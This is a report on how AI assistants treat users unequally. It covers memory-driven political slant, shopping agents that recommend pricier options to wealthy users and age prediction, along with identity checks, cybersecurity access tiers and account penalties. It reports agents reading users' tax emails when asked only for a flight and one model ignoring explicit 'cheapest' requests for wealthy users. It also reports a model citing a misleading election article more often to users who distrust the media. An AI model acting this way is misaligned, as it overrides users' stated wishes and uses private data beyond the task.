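The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit that used the memories ChatGPT had collected about real people, which studies with invented profiles do not test. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. The participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT questions through their own accounts.

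The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living is your main concern. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). They received all four answers together, in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

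Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, the researchers subtracted the ordinary variation. If P is the rating of an answer with memory and T₁ and T₂ are the ratings of the two without, the excess difference is

E = average of |P − T| − |T₁ − T₂|,

where the average runs over every pairing of an answer with memory and one without. Suppose the answers without memory score −1 and 0, and both answers with memory score 1. The pairs differ by 1.5 points on average, and the two answers without memory differ by 1, so the excess is 0.5.

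Across the real answers, the excess was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side, so Democrats got slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones. Both effects are very small but unlikely to be due to chance. Slant changed most in answers to news questions.

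When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote; the judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers. Both came from the half of the answers given with memory on, which would happen about one time in four even if memory made no difference. The slant came mostly from what an answer emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, written for the journalism site Nieman Lab, Tameez (2026) quotes a further finding that answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

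Individual answers could change much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it, which recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and one rated 0 with it. His answer moved towards his own party and ended up balanced, so a shift in slant is a poor measure of whether a user is worse off.

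These results are preliminary, and the researchers expect the numbers to change as they refine the method. So far they show adaptation to users without ranking them, because each side gets answers tilted slightly towards its own views. People may still object, since supporters of both parties who want to test their views would learn less from an assistant that leans towards them. Surveys put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at anywhere from 8 to 40 per cent.

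The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of all personal data, because ChatGPT can often still access a user's full name, approximate location and some data about how they use the product when memory is off. The audit measures what memory adds to that data, so it cannot show how ChatGPT would respond with no information about the user.

### One remembered sentence and the sources an assistant cites

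The Princeton team could not see which memories had caused a change. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, controlled the memories completely. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the midterms, each with the same ten search results. The models' memory of the user was either empty or held one short item. Hagar ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

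Three of the ten results came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth was an article advancing a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar scored the first three sources in each answer as

balance = (right-leaning − left-leaning) / number of sources,

so replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one raises the balance by 2/3.

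With a memory that the user was a Republican, the balance rose by 0.125, equivalent to about one such replacement in every five answers. A memory that the user was a Democrat moved it by only 0.035 in the other direction, which could be chance. The answers already leaned left without any memory, so they may have had less room to move further that way. As in the Princeton audit, any effect was towards the user's own side. But Hagar found a clear change in the sources, perhaps because the memory came directly before the question and included the user's party explicitly, whereas a real account may hold only hints of it.

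Models did not infer a user's politics from their job. College professors in the United States lean strongly Democratic and real estate brokers lean Republican, but remembering either occupation did not significantly change the sources. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no significant effect either, so the presence of a memory was not enough on its own to change the sources.

A memory that the user liked a certain publisher had the strongest effect and was also the most legitimate to use. With it, that publisher appeared among the first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. Most readers would probably accept this, although a user who says they like a newspaper has not asked to see it first on every subject.

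One memory did make some answers worse. It recorded that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 54 per cent of answers, compared with 24 per cent without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited the article slightly less often with the memory, and none of the three OpenAI models ever cited it. Citing an article does not mean endorsing it, and Opus may have mentioned some of them to correct them. If it didn't, it gave false claims about the election most often to the people most likely to believe them.

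### Agents that know what a user can afford

Flight prices are easier to compare than the quality of political answers. An assistant that finds and buys products for a user can also read far more about them than a chatbot's saved notes contain, including their email. Researchers tested 13 models as shopping assistants in about 325,000 runs.

The study used 32 invented users, all named Alex, who differed in five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two levels. For example, Alex was either wealthy or living from one pay cheque to the next, and either a senior professional or an hourly worker. The users covered every combination, so half of the wealthy ones were hourly workers.

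The agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. Every Alex faced the same prices, so airlines weren't charging wealthy people more for the same seat, and only the agent's choice of flights could differ. The same experiment also used catalogues of health insurance plans and computer science doctoral programmes.

Alex asked simply for a flight, or for the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight or a flight under $200. Each request began with one of five openings that gave no clue about wealth, such as saying that Alex wanted to compare what was available. In the main version of the experiment, the agent could look up all five attributes with a tool but did not have to.

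For each model, the researchers calculated a **discrimination gap**,

Δ = P̄(wealthy) − P̄(poor).

P̄ is the average price of the five recommendations, taken over all of a user's requests and then over the 16 users in the group.

Suppose an agent recommends the same four flights to a wealthy Alex and a poor one, but its fifth suggestion is a $601 ticket for the wealthy Alex and a $91 ticket for the poor one. The average prices of the two five-flight lists then differ by $510 / 5 = $102. The discrimination gap would be $102 if this happened on every request to all 16 pairs of users, and about $6 if it happened to only one pair. A gap of $100 can therefore mean that every suggestion cost $100 more, or that one suggestion in five cost $500 more.

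The table gives the gaps for all four kinds of request combined. A positive figure means the agent chose more expensive options for wealthy users.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
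| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

A dash means that fewer than half of a model's completed runs recommended real items at valid prices. The researchers concluded that eight of the 13 models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users.

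Larger models did not do better. The flight gap grew from $13 in GPT-5-nano to $74 in GPT-5-mini and $107 in GPT-5, although it was slightly smaller in the newer GPT-5.5. The smallest models had small flight gaps for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30 per cent of runs, so it often had no financial information to act on. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87 per cent of runs and still recommended much the same flights to everyone, so an agent can evidently have access to a rich user's finances without spending more of their money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and these results may not apply to them.

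The researchers compared both groups with users about whom the agents knew nothing, to see which group the agents were treating differently. When the agents knew about the user, they recommended flights that were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor ones. The insurance they recommended was $172 a month more expensive for wealthy users and $14 a month cheaper for poor ones, though the $14 decrease could be due to chance. Most of the difference therefore came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users, except with doctoral programmes, where the recommendations to poorer users changed more.

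### Whether wealthier users want to pay more

There is a good case for these differences. People with more money often buy better tickets, and the expensive options had real advantages. Wealthy users got more direct flights, better airlines, higher cabin classes, and insurance with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does). Poorer users got cheaper flights and more doctoral programmes with full funding, which may have been what they needed. A human travel agent who knew the client would probably do something similar.

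Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, support this view with an experiment in which an AI agent shopped for headphones. They gave the agent a description of a consumer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants a reliable premium product, but no budget. They wrote each description to suggest a particular spending limit between $50 and $500. Another model then read the agent's conversation with a seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay. Its estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for every dollar the intended limit rose. Alavi and Nozari regard this as faithful delegation, since the agent behaves as the person described would. They also point out that a seller could use the same clues to charge that person more.

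The consultant in their experiment had asked for a premium product, whereas Alex had only asked for a flight. Wealth only roughly predicts what someone wants from a two-hour journey, and plenty of rich people fly economy. Users don't reliably prefer personalised answers either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators comparing ordinary chatbot answers preferred the one that used memory in 38.7 per cent of cases and the one without it in 41.9 per cent. When the model was instructed to personalise more, annotators chose the answer without memory 49.3 per cent of the time. They were not judging purchases, but their choices are evidence against assuming that people want an assistant to act on whatever it knows.

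The researchers acknowledge that, for neutral requests, the flight experiment cannot show whether a recommendation suited the user, because they measured prices and did not ask anyone whether it did. A request for the cheapest flight is a better test, because the user has said what they want.

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed this test badly. When users asked for the cheapest flight, it recommended flights that cost $336 on average for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. Different preferences cannot explain this $208 gap, since both groups asked for the same thing. Agents in the experiment seldom mentioned weighing price against other factors, so users would have had little reason to look for a cheaper ticket.

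For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the same test produced gaps of $21 and $20, far below their overall gaps of $107 and $198. The agent had to submit five flights even when the user wanted one, so one alternative that cost $100 more could produce a $20 gap. If the cheapest flight was still at the top of the list, the wealthy user lost almost nothing. These two models mostly did as the user asked, and the reply could still plausibly explain much of what they recommended when the user expressed no preference.

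Asking for the most comfortable flight raised the prices of recommended flights for both groups but did not close the gap. Poorer users still got cheaper recommendations than wealthy users who made the same request, although the poorer users had not asked to save money. Even if an agent recommends cheaper flights to keep them affordable, it would badly serve someone who has saved up for one comfortable journey.

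Asking for a flight under $200 worked better than asking in words for the "cheapest" one. The price limit almost eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to its estimate of what the user can comfortably afford, but cannot do this with a fixed limit.

### Reading only two emails

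To test whether limiting how much an agent can read is a useful precaution, the researchers replaced the tool that listed Alex's attributes with an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute. Wealthy and poor users had emails with identical subject lines but different contents. For example, the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" showed $847,000 in capital gains for the wealthy user and $31,400 in wages for the poor user.

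The agent could always see the subject lines, but the researchers limited how many emails it could open. The table gives the gap in flight prices.

| Emails the agent could open | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| 2 | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| 4 | $53 | $122 | $129 |
| 6 | $37 | $111 | $112 |
| 8 | $17 | $67 | $83 |
| 10 | $23 | $59 | $91 |

The agents treated wealthy and poor users alike when they opened no emails. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two, the gap between wealthy and poor users was larger than when it could look up the user's finances directly. The agents chose which emails to open, and with a limit of two, Gemini opened the two about money in 97 per cent of runs. When agents could open more, emails about Alex's health or neighbourhood presumably diluted that information. A limit on the number of emails can therefore leave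 an agent with the ones that the user would least want it to use. Qwen3.5-35B didn't follow this pattern, and its gap stayed between $79 and $87 whenever it could open two or more emails.

A tax return shows fairly plainly how much money someone has, so the assistant had little to infer. It is more troubling that the assistant used the return when the user had only asked for a flight. Someone who gives an assistant access to their inbox so that it can find a booking confirmation may not expect it to consult their tax return before suggesting a seat.

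### Blocking one attribute at a time

A more precise control would hide only one kind of information. In the next version of the experiment, the lookup tool refused to disclose one of the five attributes but left the other four available. The figures are again differences in flight prices between wealthy and poor users.

| Blocked attribute | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
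| None | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| Finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
| Employment | $117 | $224 | $197 |
| Health | $92 | $176 | $155 |
| Life events | $113 | $214 | $178 |
| Neighbourhood | $119 | $214 | $178 |

Blocking finances almost eliminated the gap, but blocking any other attribute left most of it in place or widened it. The largest increase that the researchers highlight was in GPT-5.5's insurance recommendations, where blocking the user's employment widened the gap by 40 per cent, from $122 to $171 a month. They suspect that the agents infer wealth from the remaining information, and conclude that hiding individual attributes is not enough to protect users.

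The design of the personas makes the first result less reassuring than it looks. The 32 users covered every combination of attributes, so wealthy and poor users were equally likely to be senior professionals and to live in an expensive neighbourhood. With finances blocked, nothing else the agent could see distinguished the two groups. An agent that assumed every executive was rich would recommend expensive flights to the executives in both groups, and the average difference between the groups would be zero.

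The same design makes it unlikely that agents were inferring wealth from employment when the gap grew. A simpler explanation is that each remaining attribute influenced agents more when they had fewer to consider, much as the tax emails had more influence when agents could open only two.

Outside the experiment, people's jobs, neighbourhoods and incomes are correlated, so an agent that cannot see a user's bank balance could still use their job title to estimate their wealth. The gap between wealthy and poor users does not show how much this matters. To find out, researchers would need to compare executives with hourly workers when the agent cannot see anyone's finances.

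Alavi and Nozari repeated the headphone experiment after removing all financial language from the descriptions, leaving details such as the consumer's occupation and way of life. The estimates of what the consumer would pay still rose by 85 cents for every dollar increase in the intended limit.

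## Access levels set by age, identity, payment and conduct

The flight-booking agents recommended more expensive tickets to wealthy users without being instructed to, but companies also sort users on purpose, and often publish the rules. Anthropic bars people under 18 and firms with a Chinese majority owner from using its assistant Claude, and OpenAI gives approved security specialists help that its models refuse to give other users.

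### Trust that comes with a role

A model also gives some people's instructions more weight than others' based on their roles, which is easy to mistake for an access tier. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer's instructions outrank a user's. If the pharmacy chain tells the model in its app to discuss only medicines that it stocks, Joel cannot lift the restriction by asking. He ranks lower because he is the app's user, not because of anything about him as a person. If he builds his own app, he becomes the developer, and his instructions outrank those of a pharmacist who uses it.

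Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, contains a similar order of trust. Claude should treat a developer's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer, and should treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. A developer can raise or lower Claude's trust in users within limits, for instance by telling Claude to believe what they say about their jobs.

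A model can apply this order of roles without any record of the person, and the order lasts only as long as the role does. An access tier, by contrast, depends on something the company has checked, predicted or charged for, and it still applies to the account the next day.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 based on how long the account has existed, the hours when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a user talks about.

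ChatGPT's age prediction can override the date of birth a user entered. Suppose Joel is 31 and gave his real birthday when he signed up, but his account is new, he uses it mostly late at night and he asks a lot about video games. If the system predicts that he may be under 18, his account moves to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. He gets an email and a prompt to verify his age, and he can keep using the account in the meantime.

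OpenAI then reduces some kinds of content, including graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. Joel may also lose some features, but he stops seeing advertisements, so the lower tier is better in at least one way. A parent can manage some settings only if their accounts are linked, and linking doesn't let the parent read the conversations.

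To get the adult version back, Joel verifies his age through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that he is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting his age. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but not the image. An adult whom the system has moved to the restricted version can start this process at any time, while other users can verify in advance only if OpenAI offers the option on their account.

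OpenAI acknowledges that its age prediction is imperfect, but neither the announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. Even a fairly accurate system can misclassify many adults, because adults outnumber teenagers. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the system recognises 90 per cent of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. It flags 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people in the teenage version are adults. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it chooses the safer version, which protects more teenagers but also misplaces more adults.

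For most adults, being mistaken for a minor means dealing with an email and a selfie. It is a bigger problem for a novelist in the middle of writing a murder scene, or for someone who doesn't want to give Persona a picture of their face. OpenAI could settle much of the argument about whether this burden is fair by publishing how often it happens to adults.

### Claude's age limit and identity checks

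The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, distinguishes services that give minors safer defaults from those that block them entirely. ChatGPT mostly gives minors safer defaults. Anthropic blocks minors, so an adult it misclassifies as a minor loses the whole service instead of a few kinds of content.

Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts, Gizmodo reports. Under a privacy policy that took effect in July 2026, it can also ask existing users to prove their age if there are signs that they are under 18. According to SQ Magazine, the company Yoti runs these checks, and one method estimates age from a selfie.

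New laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and pass the information to developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that Claude's mobile app uses this information to keep minors out. Anthropic cannot correct a wrong age in the store's records, so an adult wrongly listed as a minor has to contact Apple or Google. If a parent set the age years ago as part of a family group, the adult may need the parent's help.

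Face scans are also harder for some people than others. In November 2026, on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, a poster named Seamus called Yoti's app accessible but had a reservation about positioning the face (*Help with age verification*).

Anthropic introduced separate identity checks in April 2026. It may ask users to verify their identity when they open certain capabilities, during what it calls routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Biometric Update points out that the privacy policy gives no further detail about when checks happen, so users cannot easily predict a check or work out what prompted it.

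According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical, undamaged and unexpired government photo ID and a phone with a camera to verify their identity. Student cards, temporary paper documents and digital driving licences do not count. An earlier version of the page also allowed a computer's webcam, so the requirements are now slightly stricter for people without a smartphone. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, never to train models. Users who fail can try several times and then contact Anthropic through a form.

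The same page has an entry for people whose accounts Anthropic banned after they had verified themselves. The earlier version listed four possible reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, an account created in an unsupported location, other breaches of the terms, and being under 18. The current version gives only repeated violations as an example. Both versions let users appeal.

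### Regions, owners and government approval

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies anywhere that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. The reasons given in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) are that authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad could use Claude for military purposes or to train competing models.

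A further Anthropic update took effect on 12 November 2026. It covers organisations incorporated or based in an unsupported region, and those controlled by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic describes the update as a clarification. The same month, OpenAI started screening outside services that connect users directly to its models. It requires these services to investigate suspected violations.

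The ownership rule is unusually precise, but it takes no account of conduct. An engineer in Berlin whose employer is 51 per cent Chinese-owned cannot use Claude at work, however harmless the work is. If Chinese ownership fell to 49 per cent, she might be able to. Anthropic bases the rule on what a government could later force the owner to do, and good behaviour by employees would not change that.

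In June 2026 the US government influenced which customers could use particular AI models. Officials worried that new models could help attackers find software flaws. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would release GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved, about 20 in all.

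OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding access company by company, without a law, a process or oversight. The restrictions lasted only weeks. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol among its ordinary models. But during that time, access to some of the most capable models depended on decisions that excluded customers could not check against any published standard.

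### Who gets more help with security work

A defender and an attacker may send a model the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who wants to fix a flaw or from someone who wants to exploit it. OpenAI concedes that its earlier restrictions hindered people working in good faith.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access in February 2026 together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out. Trusted Access is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak, which has three levels.

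| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Anyone | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions |
| Intended work | Writing, reviewing and repairing code | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, validating repairs | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, research into new flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
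| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a hardware security key, a small device needed to sign in. Organisations apply through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask about their security work and how they plan to use the models. Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI bases its decision on identity and trust verification, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. It does not explain how much each factor counts, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

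The last factor favours large applicants. OpenAI's April plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), gives priority to firms whose work can protect thousands or millions of other people. This is a sensible way to direct limited attention to defence, but it means judging applicants on their usefulness as much as on the danger they pose. The plan would reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through intermediaries.

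An approved user gets a fairly narrow privilege. It is off by default, covers only systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and leaves other safeguards in place. The user may not extend it to customers.

If an applicant fails verification, OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt, but its support staff cannot override the result or give details about the checks. In August 2026 the rules were stricter and allowed no retries or appeals. By then OpenAI had also made a mistake in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed access from the individual accounts affected, apologised, and invited their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

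Anthropic runs a similar scheme, with three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states more explicitly what evidence applicants need. For example, a small firm that tests other companies' security can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and a recent client reference or report. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

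Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. Applicants who ask for too high a tier can receive a lower one, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so trust earned in that field does not carry over to others. A verified security researcher, for example, gets no extra help with biology.

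### What verification does for people who can't verify

A simple calculation shows why a company might want such tiers. Suppose a good answer to a security question is worth b when an honest person asks and does harm h when an attacker asks. If a share p of the people asking are attackers, answering them all does more good than harm when

(1 − p)b > ph, or p < b / (b + h).

If answering an attacker does 99 times as much harm as answering an honest person does good, the company should answer only when fewer than 1 in 100 of the people asking are attackers. Suppose 1,000 people ask and 20 are attackers. Without a way to tell them apart, the company has to refuse everyone, including 980 honest people. If an identity check clears 600 people, only one of whom is an attacker, the company can answer that group and help 599 honest people.

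The other 400 people now include 19 attackers, nearly 5 per cent, so the group looks more dangerous than it did before the check existed. The remaining 381 are honest, but some may have no passport, live in an excluded region or be unable to pay for a subscription. The check leaves them no worse off if the company would have refused them anyway, but it harms them if the company uses it as a reason to tighten the safeguards for everyone who has not passed, on the assumption that honest people can get access another way.

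OpenAI's second argument for helping defenders is that other capable models will soon be widely available to attackers, so a refusal stops fewer attacks than it seems to and still delays the people repairing software. This is a good argument against blanket refusal, but it also weakens the case for vetting, because a check achieves less when an attacker can go to another supplier. OpenAI responds by matching its requirements to the risk, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models. This is reasonable as long as its models remain clearly better than the alternatives.

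### Flagged requests and suspended accounts

Most people never apply for a special tier and encounter the safeguards only when one of their requests triggers them. Suppose Joel asks ChatGPT another question about breaking into Wi-Fi networks. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an automated check may run before he gets an answer. If the check finds that ChatGPT can answer safely, he just waits longer. Otherwise, ChatGPT may withhold the content. OpenAI says the notice about an additional check does not by itself mean that he has broken a rule.

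Joel's earlier questions may also count. In a June 2026 version of its explanation, covering its coding assistant Codex and its service for developers, OpenAI said a warning could depend on both the request and recent activity on the account. Some warnings referred to "multiple flags" across a user's conversations. So OpenAI does treat later requests differently because of earlier conduct, but within the same risky fields. None of these rules makes Joel's Wi-Fi questions affect how the assistant handles his question about ibuprofen.

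Developers who use OpenAI's most capable security models may lose access for seven days if suspicious activity passes a threshold. A developer who thinks this is wrong can ask support to restore access sooner. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a whole organisation may lose access because of one person's activity if it does not give each user a separate identifier. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the person concerned, after warnings and a human review.

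Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows broader penalties. If the company *suspects* a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. The policy doesn't guarantee a warning first. It also forbids banned users from returning through another account, so a ban applies to the person as well as the account. As at OpenAI, a blocked answer doesn't in itself count as a violation.

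Two of the policy's prohibitions are especially relevant to ranking people. The first bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". In the experiments with insulting prompts, rudeness seldom made much difference to the next answer, but a user who kept it up long enough could in principle lose their account. The second bans customers from using Claude to score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent.

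Users who receive a penalty sometimes complain that they cannot tell what they did. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a paying subscriber asks which request caused the warning and which policy it broke. Another post, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, comes from someone who had been building a tool to export account records from their own platform. They had already completed an appeal and wanted to know how to do such work without setting off the system again. Developers who don't know which action caused a warning can't reliably avoid another. Two posts can't show how common false alarms are, and the writers may have left something out.

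### What paying users get

The model that answers Hanna and Joel depends on payment, so it matters how much the models' answers differ. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) compared three OpenAI models on 1,320 answers to questions about 11 health topics, such as diabetes and fitness. GPT-4o was available to free users until February 2026. When Scherr ran the test in March, GPT-5.2-chat was the free model and GPT-5.2-thinking was the paid one.

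The table gives average results. Easier text scores higher on readability, and American health authorities recommend a score of about 60 to 80 for patient material. Tone runs from −1 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive).

| Model | Words | Readability | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (earlier free model) | 227 | 26.7 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2-chat (free) | 305 | 41.8 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking (paid) | 423 | 42.8 | 0.46 |

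The paid model's answers were much longer than those from the free model of the same date and practically no easier to read. Their readability scores differed by one point, whereas scores fell by nearly four points when a user mentioned having seen a social media influencer. Scherr reports that no answer reached the recommended level, but the highest score in the data was 70, so at least one apparently did. Nearly all the answers were still too difficult for many patients.

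Scherr also found that the paid model scored highest for bias, but this result is weak. A small classifier rated each answer for six supposedly separate kinds of bias, including gender, religion and length. The six ratings rose and fell almost together, so the classifier may have been measuring a single thing, and the choice of model explained only about 3 or 4 per cent of the variation. Scherr cautions that the scores are not confirmed signs of bias.

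The study shows that a more expensive plan can give longer, less warm answers that are no easier to understand. It did not measure whether the answers were correct, which is what Hanna would most want for her money. A model that reasons for longer may well make fewer mistakes, and OpenAI has since replaced these models on both kinds of plan.

### How the tiers compare

A user on a lower tier needs to know the rule, be told when it is applied and have a way to correct a mistake. It also matters how much of the service the tier affects.

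| Tier | Stated criteria | Notice | Correction or appeal | Confined to one purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Signals, but no weights or error rate | Email and prompt | Selfie or document | Mostly, to content and features unsuitable for minors |
| Claude's age limit | Minimum age of 18 | Message in the mobile app | Age check, or correction by Apple or Google | No, it blocks the whole service |
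| Claude's identity checks | General occasions only | Prompt | More attempts, then a form | The data is, but the effect of failing is unclear |
| Claude's regional rules | Location, ownership and control | Published in advance | Appeal form for banned accounts | No, they block the whole service |
| Daybreak | Factors, but no weights | Little explanation after a failed check | Sometimes another attempt | Yes, cybersecurity |
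| Cyber Verification Program | Detailed lists of evidence | Email with the decision | New application after seven days | Yes, cybersecurity |
| Conduct penalties | Forbidden uses, but few thresholds | Not always specific | Support or an appeal form | Sometimes, but a ban covers everything |
| Paid plans | Price and features | Visible before purchase | Change of plan | No, they affect most tasks |

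Paid plans have the clearest rules, but their effects are among the widest, so a published rule can still have large consequences. Conduct penalties are harder for outsiders to judge. A company has a good reason to keep some thresholds secret, since an attacker could use them to stay just below the limit, but this doesn't justify withholding the overall rate of false alarms. Honest users would learn a lot from the number of suspensions a company reverses on appeal, and publishing it would give attackers almost no help.

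The tiers also depend on one another. If Joel took up security research, he could not get Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access on a free account, regardless of how careful his work was or how good his references were. A subscriber who has Daybreak can lose it by moving to a plan that does not qualify. OpenAI then requires the user to fix the problem and go through another review, even though their conduct has not changed.

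## Whether unequal treatment adds up to a social score

A subscriber who loses a security tool after changing plans has not received a social score. The argument for emergent social scoring, that many such rules and inferences can together act as a score, has six premises:

1. Assistants evaluate users' traits or conduct.
2. The evaluation makes some users consistently worse off.
3. It lasts and carries into unrelated matters.
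4. The worse treatment is unjustified or disproportionate.
5. A few models serve many services, so the same people lose repeatedly.
6. The people affected cannot see the evaluation or contest it.

The first four roughly follow the ban on social scoring in the EU's AI Act. The Act does not require the other two, but they affect whether a person can escape a bad judgement, either by getting a fair answer elsewhere or by having the mistake corrected.

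### 1. Assistants evaluate users

Some of the software around an assistant clearly evaluates or classifies users. ChatGPT's age prediction classifies accounts, and OpenAI's misuse checks can use earlier flags. But most of what an assistant infers about users is not a judgement of them. A note that a user works on building sites doesn't rank them below anyone, and a model's guess about their schooling may be discarded without affecting the answer they get.

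This objection is not decisive, because in law classification includes sorting people without judging them. Models also readily judge people when asked. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models short scenarios in which one person helped another or refused to, for example with money or food. Each scenario included the recipient's reputation, and the models had to decide whether the first person now deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all of them approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing, but their verdicts differed when the recipient had a bad reputation. Most models' verdicts also varied somewhat with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested.

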